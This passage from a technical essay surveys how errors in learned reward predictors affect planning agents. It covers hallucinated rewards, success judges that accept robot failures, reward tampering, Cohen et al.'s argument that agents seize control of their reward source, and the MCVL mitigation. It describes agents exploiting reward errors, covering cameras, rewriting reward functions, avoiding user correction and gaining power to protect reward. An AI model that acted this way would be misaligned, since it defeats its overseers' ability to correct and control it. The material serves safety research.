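The game can't produce the malformed explosion, so no recording of the game can show what reward it should get. A scoring rule could give it 0 points or 1,000 and still be right about every image the game can produce. For planning, the best reward is 20, because the agent has hit the bullseye. But that holds only for this model, since another flawed model might draw the same image after a miss.

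Talvitie's remedy is to train the reward predictor on the model's own outputs:

1. Start the real game and the learned model from the same state.
2. Carry out the same sequence of actions in both.
3. At each step, pair the model's image with the reward that the real game gave.
4. Train the predictor to output that reward for that image.

This training reduces the *hallucinated reward error*,

Σ γ^(t−1) E| R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t) |,

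where s_t is the real state and z_t is the model's state after the same actions. Talvitie proves that the average error in the returns predicted for these rollouts is never larger than this sum. The sum has no separate term for wrong images, so a model that draws nonsense can still support good plans if the rewards come out right. The proof assumes that the real dynamics are deterministic and that the rollouts choose actions without looking at the state, as random rollouts do.

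In the experiments, the planner evaluated each action with 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. With the small patch, planning failed when the reward came from a hand-written rule that was perfect in the real game, because the rule checked for correct explosions and the model never produced one. Planning also did poorly with a reward predictor trained on real images. With a predictor trained on the model's images, planning did about as well as it did with a perfect model, provided that the dynamics model had also trained on its own outputs.

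MuZero's training is similar, because it compares rewards predicted from the model's own hidden states with real ones. But both methods train the reward predictor only on states that the model produces for action sequences in the training data. A planner that searches more widely can reach other impossible states, where training has not corrected the predictor.

### A third error term

A planner with a reward predictor computes J(T̂, R̂), and the difference between this and the intended reward splits in three:

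J(T̂, R̂) − J(T, R\*) = [ J(T̂, R̂) − J(T, R̂) ] + [ J(T, R̂) − J(T, R) ] + [ J(T, R) − J(T, R\*) ]

The first term is the model bracket, now computed with the predicted reward. The new middle term, the *predictor bracket*, measures how much the predictor overestimates the reward for what really happens. The reward bracket is unchanged. To measure J(T, R̂), an engineer runs the plan and gives the real recording to the reward predictor, so nobody has to decide what reward an impossible image should get.

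Suppose the boat's planner predicts 18 points for a new route. The reward predictor gives the video of the real run 13 points, the game awards 10, and the designer values the result at 4. The successive differences are 5, 3 and 6, for a total gap of 14. A perfect dynamics model would remove the first 5 points and leave the other 9.

Often there is no written reward, and the agent's only reward is the predictor's output, R̂. In that case R̂ is itself the proxy reward, so the last two brackets merge into one. Exploiting the predictor's mistakes on real states is then ordinary reward hacking.

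The errors can also cancel. Suppose a predictor trained mostly on Shooter's malformed explosions correctly gives them 20 points but gives a real bullseye explosion only 5. Ignoring the points lost by shooting, the model bracket is 15 and the predictor bracket is −15, so the planner's forecast is exactly right. If an engineer then repairs the dynamics model so that it generates proper explosions, the forecast falls to 5 and the agent may stop aiming for the bullseye. An engineer who repairs the dynamics model should therefore retrain the reward predictor too.

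### Searching against the reward predictor

Planning may make a reward predictor's errors harder to fix than trial-and-error learning does. The argument starts from generous assumptions. People judge outcomes perfectly, but collecting their judgements at every step is impractical, so a predictor learns from a sample of them. The predictor and the agent train side by side, so people can label anything new the agent does. The agent pursues only the predicted reward. The predictor is wrong only about some situations unlike those it trained on.

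An agent that learns by trial and error has to do something before the reward can reinforce it, so people can see odd behaviour, label it and correct the reward predictor before the agent learns to repeat it. A planner can find the same error without acting. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that tries 1,000 plans in the real world has a 0.1 percent chance of trying an overrated one. A planner that scores 10 million plans in simulation will almost certainly find one, and will choose it if no other plan scores higher.

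People can label the outcome only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. A capable planner might also predict that these labels will be used to correct the reward predictor. If the current predictor gives a low score to what the agent would do after the correction, the planner has a reason to prevent the correction.

Better predictors may make fewer such errors, and the plan they rate highest may be good enough even if it isn't the best. But the predictor would have to be reliable in every situation the planner can search, which is a much larger set than the situations near its training data. The mosaic that a classifier labelled a tabby cat shows how far a search can end up from anything a person would accept.

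Other replies add a safeguard. Detecting unfamiliar outcomes is easier than valuing them correctly, so a detector could penalise them. The planner would then search for outcomes that the detector misses, and the penalty would also discourage good outcomes that happen to be new. The agent could use the lowest score from several predictors, although they may all make the same mistake. Keeping the agent close to known behaviour limits the search but reduces performance somewhat.

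People could also judge the planned outcome before the agent acts. An exact simulator would show them what the plan will do, but they might approve a bad plan if a learned model falsely shows it going well. This safeguard is therefore weakest where the dynamics are uncertain as well as the reward.

The argument shows how a planner could get past human correction, but not how often it would. That depends on how many overrated outcomes the agent can reach and how harmful they are. Nobody has measured either for a capable planner.

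### Success judges that accept failures

Robot experiments from 2026 show more clearly what errors current reward predictors make. Many of these predictors are vision-language models that take a video as input and predict whether the robot has completed its task.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy in a simulator with only such a judge's verdicts as the reward. The robot had to pick up a nut and fit it in place, but the judge often labeled the attempt a success while the robot was still picking up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, yet the policy never completed the task. Because the policy trained and ran in the same simulator, the judge's errors caused the failure.

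As a remedy, a second model rewrites the judge's instructions and tests each version on clips cut from three to ten demonstrations. It looks for instructions that maximise

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI for physical tasks, reports that for placing a can, the share of unfinished clips that the judge accepted fell from 26.1 percent to zero on the demonstrations, but the judge then recognised only 68.8 percent of the real successes. This trade-off is often good for training, because missing a success slows learning, while accepting a false one teaches the wrong behaviour. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the new instructions improved policy learning in several simulated tasks, and a real robot trained with them also learned to put a lid on a pot.

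Judges have particular trouble with physical contact. *FailBench* (2026) tested them on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. They were reliable when they could recognise a failure by seeing which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, no model scored above 0.60 in balanced accuracy, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Five of the models fine-tuned for failure detection could be compared directly with the general models they came from, and all five did worse. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked models to classify why attempts succeeded or failed, and some often reported that the gripper had tried to grasp an object when it had touched nothing.

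Video generators also model physical contact poorly, so the two errors can reinforce each other when the judge accepts a grasp that happened only in the video.

Optimising a policy against a learned reward model makes the model's errors matter more. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a policy trained this way succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also handled the wrong object 10.9 points more often. When the reward came from the simulator's own success signal, success also rose, and wrong-object failures increased by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

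A judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that the remaining failures can be harder for a fixed judge to detect. In one case, a judge accepted 31.1 percent of "hover" failures before the policy improved and 50.0 percent afterwards. If such failures fell from 40 to 25 in every 100 attempts, the judge would still accept about 12 of them. An engineer should therefore retest the judge on the current policy's failures and record the number of failures.

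A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which videos it is tested on. In the GroundedDream experiments, Liu and colleagues tested their judge on 500 held-out videos from a physics simulator, and it was right about 468. In 24 of the 32 errors, it accepted a failed attempt, which it did for about 11 percent of all failed attempts. But during policy training, the judge scores generated videos. Like Talvitie's hand-written rule, it could be accurate on real images and wrong about the generator's flawed ones.

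*DreamTrue* (2026) separates the video model's errors from the automatic judge's by having people assess the generated videos instead, without knowing which model made them. In 240 simulated episodes, an existing video model called Ctrl-World showed 26 successes where the policy had actually failed, and DreamTrue's own model showed 12. An engineer can extend this test by having both people and the automatic judge assess real and generated videos of the same attempts, which also shows whether the judge does worse on generated videos.

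The way a judge combines its scores can also create an exploit. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the video generator itself. They found that some videos received high scores even though they hid defects behind blur or shadow, barely moved, simplified the background or broke physical laws. Two existing reward models gave positive scores to all 60 test clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome.

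Their own judge rates task completion T, physical plausibility P and visual quality V, and combines them as

(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P).

A clear, physically plausible video of a complete failure (T = 0, P = 1, V = 1) scores 0.30 under this formula. A poor-quality video with partial progress but major physical defects (T = 0.45, P = 0.25, V = 0.3) scores 0.25, so training would favour the video of complete failure.

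Li and colleagues added a rule that gives zero reward if the task has failed or if the video hides something essential. The rule cut positive scores on the 60 clips from 48 to 0 with one base model and from 51 to 3 with the other. However, a separate model labeled these clips, and Li and colleagues had used them while developing the judge, so its error rate on new videos may be higher.

### Tampering with the source of reward

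An agent might also interfere with the system that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this *reward tampering* and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly designed reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback used to train that program. It can also tamper with the function's input, for example by putting a picture in front of its camera.

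A planner that searches over legal chess moves can't plan to tamper with its reward, because its simulator contains no move that changes how the game is scored. An exact copy of a whole computer program might contain such a move, since some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through moves in the game. A model learned from observed rewards may represent tampering without anyone intending it. If a robot's recordings include moments when something covered the camera and the reward rose, the model may learn that covering the camera earns reward. A planner can then make covering the camera part of a new plan that nobody has seen.

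Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Suppose each diamond in the goal area earns 1 point per step and each rock loses 1, but stepping on a certain tile makes rocks earn 1 point too. An agent that maximises the reward it expects to observe will step on the tile, then deliver a diamond and two rocks for 3 points per step.

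Their solution is to score imagined futures with the reward function the agent has now. If Θ_t stands for the function's settings at time t and k is the present, the planner replaces

Σ R(s_t; Θ_t) with Σ R(s_t; Θ_k).

Under the present reward function, the tampering plan earns 1 − 2 = −1 point a step, and delivering only the diamond earns 1, so the agent has no reason to step on the tile. To score plans this way, the planner must predict states and then score them separately. A model like MuZero's, which directly predicts the reward the agent will observe, would include the extra reward from tampering.

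Protecting the present function can create another problem if that function is wrong and the user wants to correct it. An agent that expects its later actions to follow the corrected function will try to avoid the user, because those actions would score badly under its present one. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the correction or to seek it, provided that the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function does not directly affect that state. Its actions may still make a later, corrected goal impossible to achieve.

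To discourage tampering with the input, the reward function can score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that sticks pictures of diamonds on its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. If the beliefs are the hidden states of a learned model, the function that scores them is another reward predictor, with errors that a planner can exploit.

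### Agents that learn what produces their reward

Scoring futures with the present reward function assumes that the agent has one it can apply to imagined states. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that must instead learn its goal from the rewards it receives.

A popular account in The Decoder illustrates the argument with a camera that reads a number from a display and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number is meant to show how well things are going in the world. The agent can hypothesize that it earns reward for improving the world, or that it earns reward when the camera sees a high number. As long as the display works as intended, every reward fits both hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second, so the agent has a reason to take control of what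 the camera sees.

The argument requires an agent that plans towards a learned goal in an environment it doesn't fully know. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about that environment, including where its reward comes from, and it must be able to interfere with the source of the reward. The conclusion that this would endanger people also requires that the agent could gain enormous power and defeat people who tried to stop it. The agent would then keep using more energy to protect the camera, since it could always make damage a little less likely.

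The main objection is that an agent trained by reward may not have reward as its goal. A person can predict that a drug would feel extremely good and still refuse it, because taking it would change what they care about. A trained policy might likewise pursue whatever goals its training happened to instil. The objection is weaker for a planner that explicitly compares futures by predicted reward, because its code makes it choose the one with the highest. But even that planner will tamper only if its model predicts that tampering will increase reward, and a model trained on ordinary recordings may never have learned this.

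Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and risk aversion, and have concerns about each. They argue from theory and don't establish how capable an agent must be for the problem to appear.

### Rejecting experience by earlier standards

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn the idea of judging by present standards into a training method, MCVL. The agent first learns a reward predictor and a value function from data that contain no reward hacking. It then checks new experience before learning from it:

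1. The agent takes a step and compares the reward it receives with the predicted reward. If they are close, it stores the step as usual.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on the stored experience alone, and the other trains equally long with the new step included.
3. It simulates both copies and scores them with its present reward predictor and value function.
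4. If the copy that learned from the new step scores lower, the agent discards the step and starts a new episode. Otherwise it stores the step.

If each score is within ε of the copy's true intended return, the difference between the two scores is wrong by at most 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects any step that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and accepts any step that would raise it by more than 2ε. A less accurate reward predictor weakens this guarantee by increasing ε. With the usual gridworld settings (γ = 0.95 and 30 simulated steps), a prediction error of 0.1 points per step can add about 1.6 points to ε.

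Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In one gridworld, a tile gave the agent 5 points but drew it away from moving a box to the top. A robot arm could earn 50 points by holding still in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary agents learned to collect these bonuses. MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward.

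MCVL needs clean starting data. Without them, it hacked the reward like an ordinary agent. Opryshko and colleagues collected the gridworld data in versions with the hack removed. For the robots, data from random actions were enough because those actions rarely triggered the bonus.

Most of the tests also used the true dynamics to simulate the copies. A learned model worked just as well in the box-moving gridworld, the only task tested with one. In a tomato-watering task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and MCVL succeeded only with a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. A model learned from what the agent sees could wrongly predict that using the bucket waters the tomatoes.

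A simpler method, which freezes the reward predictor after the initial training and lets the agent learn from all the data using predicted rewards instead of observed ones, did nearly as well. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection can come from the early predictor alone. But the frozen predictor caused severe reward hacking in a task where it had learned to predict a penalty incorrectly. In one of the ten runs with a four-legged robot, the policy also exploited errors in the frozen predictor, and its predicted return rose far above anything possible while its real performance collapsed.

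MCVL can't correct a bad reward that its predictor has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the CoastRunners boat. If the predictor has learned that bonus targets earn points, circling scores well by the agent's current standards and MCVL accepts it. The checks also made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. MCVL examines a step only after the agent has taken it, so it can stop the agent from learning to repeat an act of tampering but can't prevent the first one.
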